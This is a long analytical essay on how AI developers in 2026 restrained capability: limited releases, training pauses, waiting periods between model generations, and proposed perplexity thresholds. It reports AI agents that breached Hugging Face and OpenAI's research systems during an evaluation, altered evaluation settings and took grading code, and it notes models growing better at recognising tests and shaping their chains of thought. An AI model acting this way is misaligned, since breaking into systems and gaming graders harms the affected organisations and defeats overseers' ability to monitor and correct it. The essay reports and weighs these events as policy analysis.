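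Withholding a model may lengthen the developer's lead, because competitors can't use distillation to learn from a model they can't query. But the developer forgoes sales to any customers who would have paid for the better model. Anthropic charged its partners 2.5 times as much for Mythos Preview as it later charged the public for Fable 5, but it limited access to about 50 organisations at first and roughly 200 from June.

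Outsiders also find it harder to check a company's claims. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that some of their claims were difficult to verify because they could not give details of the unpatched flaws, which made up more than 99% of the total. Instead, they published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from documents. When Anthropic publishes a document, anyone can recalculate its hash and confirm that the company had the same document in April. This proves that Anthropic did not invent the finding afterwards, but the hash doesn't help anyone assess the finding before the document is published.

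*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic published a 244-page model card for Mythos, the first it had issued for a model it was not selling. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and found it better at hacking than any earlier model but unable to attack well-defended networks reliably, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. Because the institute had access to the model, it could correct Anthropic's account in a way that independent researchers could not.

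General release only partly solves this problem. *Behold Mythos!* points out that Anthropic did not disclose Fable 5's size, architecture, training data or methods when it released the model. Customers could test how the model behaved but could not examine how it worked. Evaluators inside the company can see more, including models that are not for sale. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes Anthropic's commitment to give these evaluators the same access as employees, but thinks the company has fallen short in practice, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property.

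### Scarcity as advertising

Critics suspect that companies call models too dangerous to release as a form of marketing. After the announcement of Mythos Preview, Reddit users debated whether it was hype or marketing and compared it with GPT-2, according to InfoQ (2026). Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that people would respond to Anthropic's policy proposals by accusing the company of using frightening scenarios to promote itself or proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists "marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" as one of several readings of Amodei's September call for a slowdown, though Alberto chose to take Amodei at his word.

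Amodei acknowledges the accusations of hype and regulatory capture in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and says that Anthropic has tried to put "prudence over profit". He adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that this caution has often meant giving up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead. Mowshowitz accepts this only in part. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into a decision in ways that outsiders can't see.

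Critics of Mythos Preview's limited release are probably right that scarcity brought publicity, and the programme also introduced the model to some of the world's largest buyers of software. But the comparison with GPT-2 is weak, because Anthropic had stronger evidence of danger. In 2019 OpenAI feared that people might misuse fluent text, and it found little sign that they did. Anthropic could point to specific software flaws that maintainers had confirmed and fixed, and a government institute agreed that the model was better than its predecessors. In 89% of a sample of 198 reports, outside security experts gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model had.

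Marketing is a poor explanation for OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1. The company did not sell the model to anyone, and it said publicly that the model was more deceptive than the one already on sale.

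## Training runs paused and delayed in 2026

OpenAI paused part of its training in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic postponed its next large training run that autumn. Both decisions came after AI agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. Stopping or postponing training is capability restraint in the strict sense because the developer gets the model later or not at all, whereas OpenAI gave up a product but kept the model when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

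### A break-in, a pause and a letter

In mid-July, Hugging Face detected an intruder in its data-processing systems. KTVU reports that on 21 July OpenAI announced that the intruder was its own AI, which had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers. The AI agents were taking a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

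OpenAI says that on 19 July five of the agents also built on other agents' work to run commands on its own research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. After finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks.

OpenAI's two-week pause covered one stage of training on one group of models, and the company had little choice. Reinforcement learning depends on accurate scores, and agents that can change evaluation settings can corrupt those scores. A company that cared only about performance would also have stopped until it had secured its computers. The pause was long enough for repairs but not for much research into why the agents behaved as they did. OpenAI released its next flagship, Astra, on 3 September, so the pause can't have delayed it by much.

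On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI could make the future dramatically better, but that nobody can guarantee it. They also wrote that the companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. Society, they added, "may need the option to buy time" to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

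The list that akrolsmir (2026) copied in *Pacing the Frontier* that day had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. A day later there were 1,224, as Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Amodei signed, as did the Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Ben Mann. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* lists OpenAI's Pachocki, its chief research officer Mark Chen and its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba among the signatories.

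The signatories wanted governments to have the means to slow AI development if that became necessary. They did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, and they promised nothing themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so the signatories were not acting against their employers. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials, Axios reports. The letter is therefore good evidence of what the companies were willing to say in public, but only weak evidence of what they would do alone.

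### Two essays in September

In *An Alien Mind*, published in early September, Pachocki promised that OpenAI would withhold further scaling when needed, but also defended its pursuit of recursive self-improvement. These commitments conflict once a slowdown is needed, and Pachocki leaves it to OpenAI to judge when that is. The summer pause shows that the company will stop training when something has visibly broken, but not whether it would hold back a run when its models were behaving well and its staff were unsure why.

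In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents more capable than the one that attacked Hugging Face, but no better behaved, could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

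Amodei did not treat the attack as OpenAI's problem alone. On 30 July Anthropic had disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations, which its staff discovered by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Meta and Google later reported break-ins by their own models, according to KTVU. Amodei's essay attributed Anthropic's incidents partly to "imperfect filtering of broken training environments", as reported in Spanish by Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). A model that trains in a broken environment can earn rewards by exploiting the fault, so it may learn to look for such faults elsewhere.

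Amodei did not support the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023. He says developers could have done little with the time, because studying the alignment of that year's models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Models in 2026 could act for themselves, deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers had plenty to examine. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend it on alignment.

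The essay sets out three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first. Infobae objects that this step lets other people check what Anthropic does but doesn't slow the company down. The outlet compares the essay with the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had just left, saying the industry was gambling with people's lives. According to Infobae, the essay and the resignation share the same diagnosis and differ only over what to do about it.

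In a CBS interview the next day, Amodei suggested that evaluators could help set a speed limit by telling companies what pace they can keep up with, as 龙 reports in *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*. Amodei also said that slowing down did not mean panicking or shutting everything off. His idea would work only if Anthropic agreed to wait for its evaluators, but in September it had agreed only to give them access.

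His competitors quickly supported him. Altman said pacing had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, and Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis also backed the proposal. Trump rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to curb China's AI, Alberto reports. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay.

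### Was Anthropic improving twice as fast?

Amodei's first reason for slowing down depends on a claim that outsiders could not check in September. On 5 November METR published a study estimating that Anthropic's rate of improvement was about twice its rate from March 2024 to October 2025. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They measured progress by models' scores on well-specified tests and concluded that AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

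Anthropic's unreleased models made a large difference to this result. Mowshowitz reports that they rule out a single jump in capability with Mythos and growth at the old rate otherwise, which someone could still argue from the public models alone. He also reports that adding the latest internal model raised the estimate from about 1.7 times the old pace to about 1.9. METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing. Several experts had expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year.

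Anthropic had redacted the strongest evidence, including the analysis of bottlenecks, to avoid helping competitors, so critics could not examine it. One sceptic quoted by Mother Jones said the report "is missing too much". METR's Ajeya Cotra, who finds the result alarming, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Others doubted that METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted many of the conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was contributing.

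Naam raises a different objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*: tests overstate AI's abilities. He mainly criticizes METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on 20 November, METR reported that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for the best public models. Naam argues that real work is messier than tests with checkable answers, and that at OpenAI the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies.

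OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A success rate of about half at that length suggests that their horizon on real research is roughly a tenth of 27 hours. Naam couldn't test METR's finding about Anthropic directly because he had little or no data from the company, which has published less than OpenAI.

His objection is strong against forecasts that treat a 27-hour score as 27 hours of useful work. It is weaker against the finding that Anthropic's pace has doubled, because METR compared test scores in both periods. If tests overstate the ability of new and old models equally, the ratio between the two rates is unaffected. The ratio would be too high only if Anthropic had become better at raising test scores without matching gains on real work.

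### What Anthropic postponed

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It had recently decided to require higher standards of alignment and security before training them, and it did not yet meet those standards. Amodei described the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, and said that no safety or security incident had prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage.

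Whereas OpenAI paused training in the summer after something had gone wrong, Anthropic postponed a run before it started so that it could fix weaknesses that, by its own account, nobody had yet exploited.

Only the large run stopped. Smaller-scale research continued, and in a note to the essay Amodei says it will recover some but not all of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic will postpone the run again if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security work by January. It has not published the standard it will apply, so outsiders won't be able to tell whether it met that standard or lowered it.

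Over the preceding months, Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) teams. Mathur reports that the company was moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders. These transfers may hold back capability more than the delay does, because they take experienced researchers away from the small-scale work that would otherwise make up for lost time.

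Much of the new work protects Anthropic's models from theft. The company must now train and run its most sensitive models on computing clusters with tightly restricted access, and it plans to move more of its research into similar environments. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and is replacing outside software with its own where it can. The alignment work includes improving the pretraining data and the reinforcement learning environments. Amodei had attributed the summer's incidents partly to those reinforcement learning environments.

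Anthropic says it assesses the safety and monitorability of significant algorithmic advances before using them in training. Researchers had asked for this kind of check during the dispute over Astra's hidden reasoning. The check restrains Anthropic only if the company sometimes rejects a method that would make its models more capable.

Amodei presents the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The company can therefore adopt or drop them more easily.

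### A two-week wait between generations

Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic may still use the model for alignment, safety and security research during the wait, once it has cleared the model as safe for internal use. This is the measure aimed most directly at recursive self-improvement, because it gives human researchers time to study each new model before it helps build the next one.

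Amodei compares such a wait to a control rod, which engineers push into a nuclear reactor to slow the chain reaction. As the self-improvement loop speeds up, a fixed wait lengthens each turn by a larger percentage. If a company needed 120 days for each generation, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 12%. If AI cut the 120 days to 14, the same wait would double the cycle.

But the loop doesn't stop during the wait, because researchers can keep using the previous model. At METR's doubling time, a model that is 14 days older has a time horizon about 8% shorter. If the doubling time fell to one month, it would be about 27% shorter. The wait therefore slows the loop only slightly at the current pace, and would slow it more strongly only if progress accelerated a great deal.

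The exemption for safety work is sensible, since a new model may be the best tool for finding its own faults, but it is hard to police. The blog Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capability work. Some projects serve both purposes, such as better training environments, which can make a model more honest and more capable. The blogger, who runs coding agents every day, compares the wait to giving an agent written rules, which it can ignore, instead of writing code that makes the forbidden action impossible.

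### How much time the measures buy

At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months for task length, six weeks is 0.38 of a doubling. If all progress at Anthropic stopped for six weeks, the length of task its models could complete at any later date would be about 23% shorter than otherwise. For example, it would be about 21 hours instead of 27. Anthropic gave only months for the old and new start dates, so the delay could be as long as 13 weeks, from the first day of November to the last day of January. That would be 0.83 of a doubling and would reduce the 27 hours to about 15.

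All these figures are upper limits because progress did not stop. The AI Futures Project estimated the real effect with a model that simulates AI gradually taking over AI research. The forecaster Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the six-week pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he suspects the model slightly underestimates the effect.

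The estimate is so low because research and development continue during the delay. A new model's capabilities depend on the methods used to train it as well as the size of its training run, and researchers can keep improving those methods. When the run starts, it uses better algorithms than it would have in November. The main loss is that the finished model begins to help with research six weeks later than planned.

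A simple calculation shows how a six-week delay to a model can set research back by only a few days. Suppose the delayed model would make research 6% faster than the model it replaces. A 42-day delay would then lose about 6% of 42 days of progress, or two and a half days. The AI Futures Project's simulation is much more detailed than this illustration. A 6% speedup looks low for a new generation of models if AI has already caused most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace. If the new model made research 25% faster, the loss would be ten and a half days.

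The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again and again. Gould and Bostock ran the same organisation's latest simulation for *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Together with Lifland's results, their estimates are:

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
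| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |

Lifland's results have wide uncertainty ranges. Lifland also assumes that Anthropic will keep to the wait throughout the period in which AI takes over research, although the company has promised only an experiment. Lifland calls the commitment non-negligible and thinks practising the technique is useful in itself.

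Amodei's proposals are better judged by his own goal than by the calendar. He wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time. In their simulation, even a 60-day wait, the shortest he wants the law to impose on every frontier developer, delays superintelligence by only about four months.

The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher. After the first essay, he compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing to 50 km/h. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he revises the slower speed to 85 km/h. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six 14-day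 waits would then add up to 84 days, but the effective delay would be shorter because research continues with older models.

These criticisms are right about the size of the delay, but the six weeks can also improve security. If Anthropic secures its computers before it trains the new model, the model will be harder to steal from its first day, even if it arrives only three days later than it otherwise would have. The measures are much more convincing as a way to gain time to prepare for one model than as a way to slow the field.

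### The price and the doubts

Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By that reckoning, Anthropic may have given up about half of a three-month lead. It had warned investors in its October prospectus that safety measures could slow its gains relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei also wrote of "costly delays" in launching models internally and to customers.

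Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, Tech Trenches reports. The blog infers that investors saw no cost in a six-week delay, but acknowledges that the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at the end of that day, which forced some funds to buy. Anthropic had also disclosed the delay in its prospectus before the shares began trading, so investors could already have taken it into account. Salesforce, Adobe and Workday were among the companies whose shares fell on 30 November. Mynavi News links this to Amodei's remark that Claude was helping Anthropic to replace outside software.

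Google and OpenAI both released flagship models in mid-November, after Anthropic had decided to postpone its run. Those releases show what Anthropic risked by waiting, but not how its rivals responded to the delay, since they must have started training the models well before it. Anthropic's customers lost nothing at first, because Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November. Any commercial cost will appear in 2027, if Anthropic's next model arrives late and a competitor's doesn't.

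Tech Trenches calls the delay "a pause you cannot see" and complains that Anthropic alone decides when it ends. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post on the forum LessWrong asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that using such a public statement as cover would be so outrageous that an employee would expose it.

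Anthropic has agreed to give six outsiders from METR access similar to that of employees, so they would be well placed to notice if a large training run started early or if the staff transfers never happened. They could also check whether the new model stays out of capability research for 14 days. How useful their checks are depends on what Anthropic shows them and lets them publish, and critics of the redacted November study have good reason to question whether that will be enough.

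Some people accept the facts but doubt the strategy. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to outlaw superintelligence, wrote in response to the essay that "Laws are better" than blog posts (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic, by racing for the lead to set a good example, encourages others to race too.

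Amodei says that a company can raise its competitors' standards more effectively when it is ahead, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. He denies that this approach means building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. In October, he wrote on X that Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead by holding Mythos back from February to June.

Roger Dearnaley, a LessWrong reader, gave a fuller defence of continuing while asking everyone to slow down. Suppose Amodei thinks there is about an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a competitor does. Then stopping alone would make a disaster more likely, even though a 20% risk is terrible. The argument is valid, but it depends entirely on the gap between the two estimates. Every developer has an incentive to believe that it is the careful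 one, and if each puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rivals' at 60%, none of them will stop.

Amodei calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz can't find an explanation of why Amodei thinks AI can be built safely, or of how he would discover that he was wrong. Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would favor an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company took part.

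## Proposals for a shared limit on capability

A developer that holds back alone risks losing customers and influence to rivals that don't. A limit on every frontier developer would remove most of that risk. In May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI suggested a collective agreement to limit the growth of AI capability, according to Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare*. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a way to measure that growth. Within two weeks, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for legal thresholds, and his colleague Jared Kaplan explained why he thought OpenAI's measure was not enough.

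### Perplexity and cross-entropy loss

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Cross-entropy loss measures how well the model predicted the tokens that actually came next. It is the average logarithm of the probabilities the model gave those tokens, with the minus sign dropped. Raising the base of the logarithm to the power of the loss gives the perplexity.

*Understanding perplexity in language model evaluation* uses the example phrase "the dog barks", with each word as one token. The model gives "the" a probability of 0.5, then "dog" 0.3, then "barks" 0.2. The natural logarithms are −0.693, −1.204 and −1.609, so the loss is 1.169 and the perplexity is *e*^1.169, or 3.22. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among about three equally likely words. A better model that gave the same words 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 would have a loss of 0.877 and a perplexity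 of 2.40. Perfect prediction would give a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

With logarithms to base 2, the first model's loss would be 1.69 instead of 1.169, but its perplexity would still be 3.22. Converting a published loss into a perplexity therefore requires knowing the base.

A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a program can use short codes for likely text and long codes for unlikely text. When the loss is calculated with base-2 logarithms, it is the average number of bits needed per token.

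### OpenAI's figures and Pachocki's common limit

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from training a very large compressor. OpenAI tests its base models on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of their training data. Pachocki linked the results to abilities that appeared along the way, which Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* summarises:

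| Model | Log-perplexity | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

These numbers are logarithms of perplexity, so they are losses. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual in machine learning, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the recent model, and the future window is around 2.0. In base 2, the three perplexities would be 2.0, 1.7 and 1.6. Ratios between losses don't depend on the base. If both models split the code into the same tokens, a compressor built on the recent model would store the same code in 23% less space than one built on GPT-3.5.

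Small differences add up over a long text. With natural logarithms, the gap of 0.15 between GPT-4 and the recent model means that the recent model assigns a typical 1,000-token file about 10⁶⁵ times the probability that GPT-4 does.

Pachocki wants AI developers to adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read chains of thought. Higher limits would follow, each with its own condition. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* points out that he named neither the first limit nor a starting date. He expects AI to help find better ways of pretraining, perhaps many in quick succession as soon as 2027, and doubts that monitoring can improve as fast. OpenAI's pretraining loss already fell much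 faster in 2026, though the company attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation.

Loss has advantages as the measure for a shared limit. Developers can predict it from small experiments, so they can tell before an expensive training run whether the model would break the limit. Loss also reflects both better algorithms and more chips. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by Mowshowitz, prefers it to computing power for that reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently.

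It is much less clear where the limit should go. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, and Pachocki agrees that this wasn't obvious in advance. A first limit at 0.70 would therefore be a guess about where the danger starts.

### Problems with the measure

Pachocki acknowledges four weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* quotes in full. One is that developers use different test data. They also split text into tokens differently, and Lambert notes in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* that changing the vocabulary is enough to lower perplexity. Suppose a second model splits "the dog barks" into six tokens instead of three but gives the phrase the same probability as the first model, 0.03. The second model predicts the phrase no better, but its loss per token is 0.584 instead of 1.169, and its perplexity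 is 1.79 instead of 3.22.

Developers can avoid this problem by dividing the total by the length of the text in bytes. The total is 5.06 bits for both models and the phrase is 13 bytes long, so both score 0.39 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, suggested this unit when Microsoft published its own figure. Microsoft's MAI-2 scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. That comparison was possible only because Microsoft uses the same tokens as OpenAI and OpenAI gave it access to the test data.

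OpenAI's own record may have the same flaw. The company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the graph doesn't correct for this. The newer vocabulary is larger, so each token tends to contain more text and is harder to predict, which would make the later models look slightly worse than they are. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement because the test set is private code.

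Loss also doesn't directly measure ability at any task. Suppose one model always gives the right word a probability of 0.45 and a particular wrong word 0.55. Its first choice is never right, and its perplexity, which is calculated from loss, is 2.2. Another model gives the right word a probability of 0.9 nine times out of ten and 0.0001 the tenth time. Its first choice is right 90% of the time, but it has a worse perplexity of 2.8 because perplexity heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove more generally that perplexity can be unsuitable for choosing between models. For large models from one developer, loss has tracked ability closely enough to be useful, but a shared limit would have to work across developers.

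Nobody knows the lowest possible loss either, because some of what programmers write is unpredictable. As models approach that floor, Pachocki expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.60, but only 13% if it were 0.30. A series of evenly spaced limits might therefore allow larger and larger gains in ability.

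A limit would also give developers a reason to want a worse score, whereas they normally try to make their models look good. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan warns that changes to training could worsen the measured loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost. As a crude example, a developer could make the model spread 10% of its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. The model's most likely word would always stay the same, but its loss would rise by about 0.1 in natural logarithms, from 0.76 to roughly 0.86. An inspector with access to the model would catch this, but it would be harder to catch a developer that left out some code similar to the test set and taught the skill at a later stage.

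### How to obey the limit and still advance

The most serious weakness of a limit on pretraining loss is that it doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning. Suppose developers had agreed in early 2024 not to train models to a pretraining loss below 0.88. OpenAI could have kept GPT-4o's level of pretraining, at a loss of about 0.904, and used reinforcement learning to produce o1 and then o3. This would have raised its score on Anthropic's index of general capability from 127 to 149 without breaking the agreement. GPT-4.5, with a loss of 0.876, would have broken the agreement despite scoring only 137.

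Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140, according to Kaplan's figures, reported by IT之家. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which is almost three years older. A strict limit on loss, set just below GPT-4's, would have permitted nearly everything OpenAI released in that time.

Pachocki proposed using perplexity together with other measurements, so the example doesn't refute his plan. It shows that the plan would have relied mostly on the other measurements between 2023 and 2025. Pretraining has mattered more since then. The loss of OpenAI's models fell a lot between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and its next internal model is even further ahead.

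A limit on pretraining alone could also do harm. Kaplan expects companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour, since faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents. In Anthropic's automated tests, misalignment scores fell as the pretrained models got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that the models have also become better at recognising tests, which could explain part of that trend. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes another of Anthropic's objections, that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods and would then jump well past the old limit as soon as it was lifted.

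But Kaplan concedes that OpenAI's concern is legitimate. Models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what appears in its chain of thought when told to. A limit on pretraining would slow this loss of monitorability, but rules about architecture can't if greater intelligence is causing it.

### What Kaplan would measure instead

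Kaplan wants developers to track loss and also test finished models. He suggests measuring general capability once all training is finished, testing directly whether a model can evade its monitors, and tracking how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies.

The test of evasion is the most useful of these because it measures the danger directly. Evan Hubinger had proposed a similar test during the dispute over Astra. A developer can forecast loss before training starts, but it can run the evasion test on a finished model only after paying to train one. General benchmarks also become useless once models reach the top scores, so someone would have to keep replacing them without changing the limit.

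Computing power would be simpler to check, and existing law uses it. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below that threshold. According to IT之家, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says a threshold of 10²⁶ alone had already left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵. It expects the change to affect it more than most developers because it believes it trains models more efficiently.

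A lower threshold would help for only a limited time. If algorithms keep cutting the computation needed for a given result sixfold each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about 15 months. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) expected this kind of rule to become outdated quickly and doubted that a regulator could easily keep it up to date. They would apply the law to large AI developers instead of particular models. That would cover all of Anthropic's models, however little computation they used, but it could miss a small company with an unusually efficient method.

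### Altman and Brockman's moving limit

On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. They argue that even a system that shares human values could escape control if people can no longer understand it. The limits would rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that Altman and Brockman call perplexity their closest approximation of a model's IQ and would combine it with other evaluations. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can still reliably monitor what a model does.

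OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future, and asked other developers to make the same commitment (Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)). The commitment doesn't define the point at which control would be lost, so it rules out no particular training run. OpenAI also disclosed that in September it had stopped training and evaluating its strongest models for a time to work on safety and security, and that this had put it at a competitive disadvantage. Its main argument for common standards is that a company that does this alone can't know whether its rivals are doing the same.

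### Amodei's thresholds and waiting period

Amodei had published his plan for legislation a few hours earlier. He wants a government agency to set capability thresholds and block companies from training or deploying models that exceed them unless safety has improved to match. He prefers this to a cap on computing power but proposed no values for the thresholds, according to Diario TI. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could stop a training run, internal use or a release.

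He also wants a legal limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement. For 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a much more capable new model to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, that length is about 8% shorter for a model 14 days older than the newest one, 32% shorter for one 60 days older, and 43% shorter for one 90 days older. A developer restricted to its older model for 60 to 90 days would therefore notice the difference.

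The phrase "much more capable" needs a definition. Without one, a company could train a series of slightly better models and never trigger the wait, unless the agency added the improvements together. The agency would also have to decide which projects count as safety work.

Amodei's limit on speed, a waiting period, would slow the cycle even if nobody knew which abilities are dangerous, but it would eventually allow every model. His thresholds could stop a developer for as long as its safeguards were inadequate, if the agency had set the thresholds at the right level.

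### Who measures and who enforces

| Plan | Who measures | Who verifies | Who is covered | What happens to a violator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki's common limit | Developers | Unspecified | Developers that agree | Unspecified |
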